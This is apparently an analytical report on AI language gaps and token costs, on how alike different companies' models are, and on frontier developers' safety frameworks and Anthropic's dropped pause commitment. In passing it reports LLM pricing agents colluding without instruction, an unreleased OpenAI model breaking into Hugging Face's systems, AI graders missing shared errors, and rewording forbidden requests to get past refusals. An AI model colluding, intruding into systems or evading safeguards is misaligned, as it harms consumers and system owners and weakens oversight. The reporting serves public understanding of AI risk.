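A poorly served language can also be more expensive to use, because developers charge by the token. Before training, a developer runs a program that finds frequent sequences of characters in a sample of text and stores them as tokens. A common English word gets its own token, while a Khmer word that is rare in the sample breaks up into single characters or even bytes, the smaller units in which computers store characters.

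Burkert and colleagues measured the average number of characters per token in each company's system. European languages close to English need about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English does. Khmer needs 2.2 times as many with Google's system, while the languages that need the most tokens with Mistral's and Nvidia's systems need 10 to 13 times as many as English. The same Khmer text can take roughly six times as many tokens with one company's system as with another's.

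At a typical four characters per token, a 120-character English sentence uses 30 tokens. A Khmer sentence of the same length would use 66 tokens with Google's system and about 400 with the least efficient one. At $5 per million tokens, a company that processes a million such sentences would pay $150 for English and either $330 or about $2,000 for Khmer, depending on the system. The extra tokens also reduce how much text a model can handle at once. A model with room for 200,000 tokens could take in about 800,000 characters of English but, in the worst case, only 60,000 of Khmer.

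The worst figures are close to what a system with no Khmer tokens would produce. A Khmer character takes up three bytes, so at one token per byte it needs three tokens. That is 12 times the quarter of a token that an English character needs.

These ratios can exaggerate the difference between languages, because sentences with the same meaning vary in their number of characters. Chinese, Japanese and Korean need 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English, but a Chinese sentence with a third as many characters as its English equivalent would need only 0.8 to 1.6 times as many tokens. Companies also charge different prices per token. The comparison between two companies' systems on the same Khmer text isn't affected by differences in sentence length, and it shows that the size of the penalty is partly the developer's choice.

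### Many speakers, little text

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared how strong 7,613 languages are in daily life with how visible they are online. They measured strength by the number of first-language speakers and by whether institutions use the language and parents pass it on. They measured visibility by combining data from Common Crawl, Wikipedia, language archives, and the datasets and AI models on the website Hugging Face. About 33 percent of languages were strong on both measures, 36 percent were weak on both, and 6 percent were more visible online than their use in daily life would suggest. About 2,000 languages, or 27 percent, which Khanna and Li call "Invisible Giants", were strong in daily life but nearly absent online.

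Khanna and Li describe the 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers. That can't be true of most of them, because the figures in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* imply that only about 360 languages have more than a million. Khanna and Li say they counted a language as strong if it scored above the median, but the median language has only a few thousand speakers. Their percentages don't quite fit that method, since they put 60 percent of languages above the median for strength. The total of 2,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many widely spoken languages AI developers neglect.

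Individual cases are more convincing. Khanna and Li contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little digital text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal. Zamir and colleagues name Saraiki, spoken mainly in Pakistan, and Kituba, spoken in central Africa, as languages with millions of speakers and very little text online. The figures that Burkert and colleagues collected contain several more:

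| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% |
| Kyrgyz | 5 | 0.013% |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% |

### Speakers, income, text or choice

The number of speakers explains little about a language's share of the archive. Icelandic and Fijian have almost the same number of speakers, but Icelandic's share is 380 times as large. Tagalog has more than 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but about a quarter of its share.

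Income better explains that first pair, since Iceland is much richer than Fiji, but it doesn't explain some of the others. The Philippines is richer per person than Kyrgyzstan, yet Kyrgyz has a larger share of Common Crawl than Tagalog does, with a sixteenth of the speakers. Paraguay, where most people speak Guarani, is richer than Nepal, but Nepali has about ten times as much text per speaker as Guarani.

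A likely reason is that many Filipinos write in English online and many Paraguayans in Spanish, which is the explanation Burkert and colleagues give for Tagalog. This reduces the supply of text in their other languages. Developers also gain less by serving these people better, because they can use English or Spanish instead, like the radio listeners who would put up with their second choice of programme.

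Khanna and Li blame colonial history for the gap between how much some languages are used and how much they appear online. They point out that the languages with the widest gaps are concentrated in formerly colonised regions, while even small European languages are well represented. Colonial history is compatible with an explanation based on incentives. Colonial rule brought English to the Philippines and Spanish to Paraguay, and companies that care only about today's customers can carry on the resulting inequality without meaning to. But Khanna and Li don't separate the effect of colonial rule from the effects of income or a second written language. They also fear a vicious circle in which people stop using a language online because AI handles it badly, leaving even less text for training, but they have no data over time to test this.

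The amount of text available in a language is the best predictor of how well a model performs in it, but other factors matter. Maltese has a tiny share of the web and still scored about 0.74 for translation. Burkert and colleagues suggest that its status as an official language of the European Union helped, because public institutions produce carefully translated texts in it. Developers' choices also affect performance. Korean and Arabic have smaller shares of Common Crawl than Czech or Indonesian, but the researchers put them in the top tier because every major frontier developer trains and tests models specifically for them. They also report that some developers exclude a low-resource language's data entirely, while others deliberately invest in it.

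None of this requires coordination. A company that improved its model's Fijian would gain little even if its rivals did nothing in response, so companies don't need an agreement to neglect the language. Alibaba is outside the Frontier Model Forum, yet its Qwen model was as strong as the others in the best-resourced languages and, like them, less reliable in the lowest-resource ones. A shortage of text and paying customers would explain this pattern. The differences between companies' models in the smallest languages also count against an agreement to neglect them.

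### Adding languages

Newer models are better at these languages. Burkert and colleagues compared models released between May 2024 and June 2026 and found that the average translation score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the bottom tier, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 in the top tier. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in the bottom tier. Top-tier scores had little room to rise, but the bottom tier's improvement is large even without the comparison. The web probably did not gain enough Fijian or Guarani text in two years to explain it, so much of the improvement probably came from better training.

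Some of that improvement may come from transfer between languages. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of Mirandese, a small language of Portugal. A model that is very good at Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese but write the language badly. Transfer also has limits. Adding languages to a model of a given size can make it worse overall, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality".

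Zamir and colleagues, at Microsoft's AI for Good lab, avoid part of this problem by adding one language at a time to an existing model. BYOL stands for "Bring Your Own Language". For a language with between 5 million and 2 billion words of usable web text, they first have an AI model clean up and expand that text. They then translate educational web pages from English to get more, continue training the existing model on the mixture, and teach it to follow instructions in the new language. Finally they combine the specialised model with the general one by adding up differences between their parameters:

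merged model = base + α(general assistant − base) + β(language specialist − base)

Here the base is the model before it is trained to follow instructions, and α and β determine how much of each set of changes to keep. The aim is to add the new language without losing English or the general assistant's safety training. In Māori and Chichewa, which is spoken in Malawi, the resulting models did about 12 percent better on average than strong multilingual models across 12 benchmarks. Versions with 4 billion parameters beat a Google model with 27 billion.

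The method doesn't work with fewer than 5 million words, so in that case Zamir and colleagues translate each question into English and the answer back. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, this improved accuracy by about 14 percent over using the model directly. Mukherjee and colleagues object to translation as a general solution, however good it becomes, because some reasoning depends on the language and culture of the person asking.

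Other projects change the data available to everyone. Common Corpus collects public-domain and permissively licensed text. *Fine PT-PT Web* collects 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese because multilingual corpora tend to blur regional varieties, and Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal. The Aya project, from the Canadian company Cohere's research lab, produced instructions and answers in more than 100 languages, but its later Aya 23 models covered only 23 languages to handle each one better.

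Switzerland has gone further with Apertus, a national model trained from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages. It met 15 of the 24 disclosure requirements, more than any release of Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. Few language communities have a rich state willing to pay to train a model from scratch. Adapting an existing model costs far less and lets a project choose its own Chichewa texts, but the project has to accept the original developer's choices for the rest of the training.

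## Experiments on how alike models from different companies are

A person who doubts an answer from ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini the same question. The second opinion is useful only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. If they don't, customers can still choose between companies on price and quality, but they get little variety of judgement.

### Why a better shared tool can make everyone worse off

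Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do damage even without a shock of this kind.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and the one that chooses second takes the best candidate left on its list. Suppose their hires are worth the following amounts on average (the numbers are only an illustration):

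| Ranking used by the firm that chooses first | Ranking used by the firm that chooses second | Value of first hire | Value of second hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Its own | 9 | 8.5 |
| Its own | Algorithm's | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm's | Its own | 10 | 7.5 |
| Algorithm's | Algorithm's | 10 | 7 |

If a firm's rival ranks candidates itself, the firm gets 8.75 on average by doing the same and 9.5 by using the algorithm. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm gets 8.25 with its own ranking and 8.5 with the algorithm. So both firms use the algorithm and get 8.5 each, although they would get 8.75 each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that leads two developers to rush their testing.

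When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second loses out because it has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often get its own first choice, who is better on average than the second choice on an equally accurate list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two general conditions, however good the firms' own rankings are, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall. A nearly perfect algorithm would still benefit both. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

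The theorem assumes a single shared algorithm. Firms could avoid the problem by buying from different AI companies, but only if those companies' models rate candidates independently.

### The same wrong answers

If two models each answered 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the questions. If they also picked at random among the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on a third of that 4 percent, or about 1.3 percent of all questions.

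Real models give the same wrong answer more often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. That would raise the 1.3 percent in the example to 2.4 percent, or higher if the models also tended to fail on the same questions. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

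Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same company with pairs from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that same-company pairs gave the same wrong answer more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and about 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

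similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two models in the example would both be right on 64 percent of questions by chance and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent, so their expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually gave the same answer on 80 percent of questions, their similarity would be (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.)

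Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because people who write tests try to make some wrong answers tempting. If one wrong option attracts 70 percent of all mistakes and the other two attract 15 percent each, two independent test-takers who both answer wrongly will choose the same option about 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). That is close to the 60 percent on Helm. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the extra similarity between accurate models. Two perfect models would lose marks only where the key was wrong, and there they would always give the same "wrong" answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how close a wrong answer is to being right.

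*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at r, the average of their forecasts has (1 + 2r)/3 of the error variance of a single forecast. That is 47 percent for people with a correlation of 0.2 and 85 percent for the three AI models, so adding the second and third models reduces the error only a little. However, the human figure comes from other research, and a surprising event can make everybody's forecast wrong in the same direction.

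*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough estimates of unknown quantities. Two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

### Hiring and grading with similar models

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. In one version, all the firms had the same vacancy and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, in which case careful independent recruiters would have rejected them too.

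When every firm used the same model, the firms hired fewer of the best candidates, as the theory predicts, but the people they hired were more likely to get a job they wanted. The firms did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more in this market than variety.

Similarity is a bigger problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models passed 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen and 67 percent of those from a Llama model. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama was right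 51 percent of the time and the smaller Qwen 41 percent. A developer that uses another company's model to check its own may therefore miss the mistakes that both make.

### Oak, hammer, serendipity

Many requests have no correct answer, so researchers compare the replies with each other. They often use software to turn each reply into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then measure how similar two replies are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the replies are unrelated.

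For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. Among the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity between two models' replies to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

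Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible replies to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent in one of the original tests. But the pairs in that test came from the same model, so the gap is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different companies' models are alike. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had asked people the same questions. People's answers might be alike too, as writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

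Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than 20 developers 96 questions that called for one-word answers, such as naming a tree, a tool or a flower. Most of the models answered each question eight times. The study doesn't use embeddings, and it compares the models with people. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers for a tree, and hammer made up 95 percent of their answers for a tool. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

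An earlier survey of US students covered 20 of the same categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' replies but only 36 percent of the students' first answers. Only 31 percent of students named an oak. The tasks were not identical, because the students had to list as many examples as they could. The students were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The one clear exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States while the models variously named Japan, France, Canada and others. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) likewise found much less variation among models than among people on tests of creativity.

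How much more alike models from different companies have become depends on the task. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare 68 models released since March 2023. On requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' models (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On more varied requests, it barely changed, falling from 0.34 to just above 0.32.

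Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, also found embeddings moving closer together, in 15 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. But they used 24 other measures, including wording, length and layout. Of the 21 measures on which the distance between models changed significantly, 14 showed the models growing further apart. One of those 14 compared replies sentence by sentence, and it matched human raters' judgements of meaning better than whole-text embeddings did. Newer models' replies seem to be more alike in their general meaning but to differ more in detail.

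### Where the likeness comes from

Overlapping training data is the best-supported cause of the likeness between companies' models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training led three companies' models to reproduce passages from copyrighted books. The amount reproduced from each book correlated at 0.90 or more between companies, and the models had largely memorised the same words. The companies had trained on much the same text of these books, though they may have collected their copies separately.

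A model's preferences seem to form while it learns from this text and to strengthen when the developer teaches it to follow instructions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by training a base model (one not yet taught to follow instructions) on about 1,000 sample requests and answers. One sample metaphor that matched the model's existing favourite, such as time as a river, raised that metaphor's share of answers to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. After one sample that compared time to a sandwich, "river" remained the most common answer, and it took five to seven copies of the sandwich sample to change the model's answers.

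Parikh found something similar in models whose developers had published each stage of training. Given a short list of popular answers, the base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. The models moved furthest towards the common answers when developers trained them on sample answers.

Companies that use similar training methods may strengthen the same preferences. Jiang and colleagues found that the automatic graders developers use in training often scored two answers differently when people liked them equally. Training with such a grader would favour one good answer over another that people like just as much. But training doesn't have to have this effect. In Parikh's test, one version of DeepSeek's V3 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while another version built on the same base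 did so in only seven.

The evidence on shared benchmarks is thinner, because none of these experiments isolates their effect. Developers who aim for high scores on the same tests have reason to train on similar tasks, which could make their models' mistakes more alike. Shared benchmarks may not explain answers like "oak", though, because no well-known benchmark rewards them.

Distillation connects models more directly. A developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and its model can pick up the other's habits along with its abilities. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026)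 reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up so much, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

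Similarity alone can't settle the dispute. In Jiang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3's replies had a similarity of 0.81 to GPT-4o's, but 0.82 to those of one of Alibaba's models, and OpenAI's models tended to resemble other companies' models in general. A model can also pick up ChatGPT's phrases from web pages that people wrote with ChatGPT. Parikh looked for unusual links among all 5,460 pairs of models and found none that stood out, though the test could easily have missed one. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A match that close is stronger evidence than ordinary similarity, and it suggests a common origin or a mistake in the data.

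None of these causes requires companies to agree on what their models should say. OpenAI gains nothing if its model names the same tree as Google's. Distillation can make two companies' models more alike even when one of them is trying to stop it.

### Programs that learned to charge more

Coordination is easier to study when programs set prices, because economists can calculate what competitive prices would be. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known experiment. Each program in their simulated market estimated the long-run profit from each possible price, given everyone's last prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated its estimate based on the resulting profit.

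The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own too, and then both gradually raised their prices again, which is the pattern of tacit coordination. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices that arise without anyone designing a program to collude.

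Later experiments used language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), AI agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them without being told to.

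Critics doubt that such results would carry over to real markets. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market where demand and the number of competitors stayed the same. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how this kind of program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) showed that prices can look collusive because programs stop experimenting too soon, before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Language models need far fewer rounds, which addresses the objection about speed, but their sensitivity to wording makes it hard to predict what a real company's software would do.

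Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In areas with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, and they couldn't see how it worked.

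These studies make it more plausible that rivals like the Perth petrol stations can keep prices high without an agreement. We can learn much less from them about how frontier developers make decisions. A pricing program repeats one simple choice, sees its rival's price at once and soon learns what a change earned. Developers can't see their rivals' training data, or tell whether a safety decision was right, as quickly or clearly. Their executives can also talk to their rivals, which the programs could not do.

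## What company documents show about acceptable risk

Developers keep most of their training data secret, but they publish a good deal about the dangers they worry about. Anthropic released the first safety framework, a policy on testing for dangerous abilities and responding to them, in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

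### From a test to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

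Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They may add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or simulated attacks by experts. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, such as software that detects misuse. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

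The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

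Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

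The threshold therefore led OpenAI to stop some work, even though its rivals had made no matching promise. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided how much work to stop. It was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Accounts also conflict over who does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

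### Harm, tolerance and the people who decide

OpenAI's framework has close counterparts in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company | Harm that counts | Level tolerated | Who decides | If a rival takes more risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Benefits must justify the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Won't promise to meet its industry-wide standard alone |
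| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leadership, on a committee's advice | May reduce safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI that escapes control | Remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" | "The appropriate governance function" | May count a rival's weak protections in favour of release |
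| Meta | Catastrophes from chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | Safeguards must be in place if a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | Chief AI Officer | Compares each model with similar ones, including rivals' |

Even within one company, documents can differ on which harms count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would count under that document but fall below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", as Google DeepMind's framework does.

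None of the phrases in the table's third column can be converted into a probability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and that it balances safety with innovation. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

xAI did once publish numbers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, quotes two limits: a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The post calls such thresholds nearly meaningless. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer. Someone who tried 20 versions would succeed at least once 64 percent of the time. Later versions follow the law more closely. xAI (2025) organised its December framework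 around malicious use and loss of control and wrote it to comply with California's law, while xAI (2026) drew on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

Companies also set different danger thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues, among other objections, that seven months at that speed would give OpenAI almost three years of progress before it crossed its own line. Google DeepMind's first threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number.

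The decision-maker is usually a senior executive who also answers for the company's commercial success. Google DeepMind doesn't identify who decides, and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's governance section as thin.

### When a rival is less careful

Under its framework, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says more bluntly that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line when it appeared.

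Google DeepMind considers other companies' public models when it judges the risk that people will misuse its own. If those models are equally capable and have few protections, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't promise in this clause to stay more careful than the other companies.

This reasoning holds for each company separately. If criminals can already use model A to plan a cyberattack, releasing model B may add little danger. Once both are out, each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, so both models stay available.

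The least careful developer can also lower the standard for others. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, three companies are at 8, and a fourth releases an equally capable model at 3. Under OpenAI's clause, any of the other three could drop to 4, without proposing it to anyone else, if it judged that this made little difference to the overall risk.

Anthropic's clauses can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match them, delaying its own models if necessary. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong safety argument, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether these conditions hold. With three companies close together at the top of the rankings in late 2026, the promise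 to delay when clearly ahead may rarely apply.

Meta also wrote in version 1.1 that if a model reached the critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in version 2 omits those words and refers only to a table of measures. But elsewhere Meta still makes developing a dangerous model conditional on safeguards it has tested.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

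GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, in its first policy, committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did, and Anthropic replaced it on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's explanation closely follows the reasoning behind the race payoff table. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested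 that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but it changed the policy because it thought the situation was likely to arise. The timing also gave critics a reason for suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A company that expects to reach a threshold soon has an interest in changing the consequences of reaching it. That interest doesn't make Anthropic's argument about competitors wrong, and both may have influenced the decision.

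The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally", it writes of the industry-wide recommendations. Its own commitments include:

- a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks;
- a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", with public updates on whether it met them;
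- an outside review when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information;
- approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

The Trust is a group of people who own no shares in Anthropic but help choose its directors. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That is much weaker than the old promise because it leaves Anthropic free to continue.

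The threshold that Anthropic had found hard to rule out in early February concerned automating entry-level research work. The new policy replaced it with the threshold about compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic said in November that it had met. METR, which had received access to the company's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic's threshold uses an earlier baseline and concerns progress in AI as a whole, so this estimate isn't quite a test of it. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers can't fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic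 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

In a November 10 amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

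Under the February policy, crossing this line does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, detailed logs of its own AI development, tests of how Claude behaves, and a report that at least one outsider reviews. Under the stricter industry-wide recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that even governments or its own employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

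Critics had objected since February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting such promises from any developer. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

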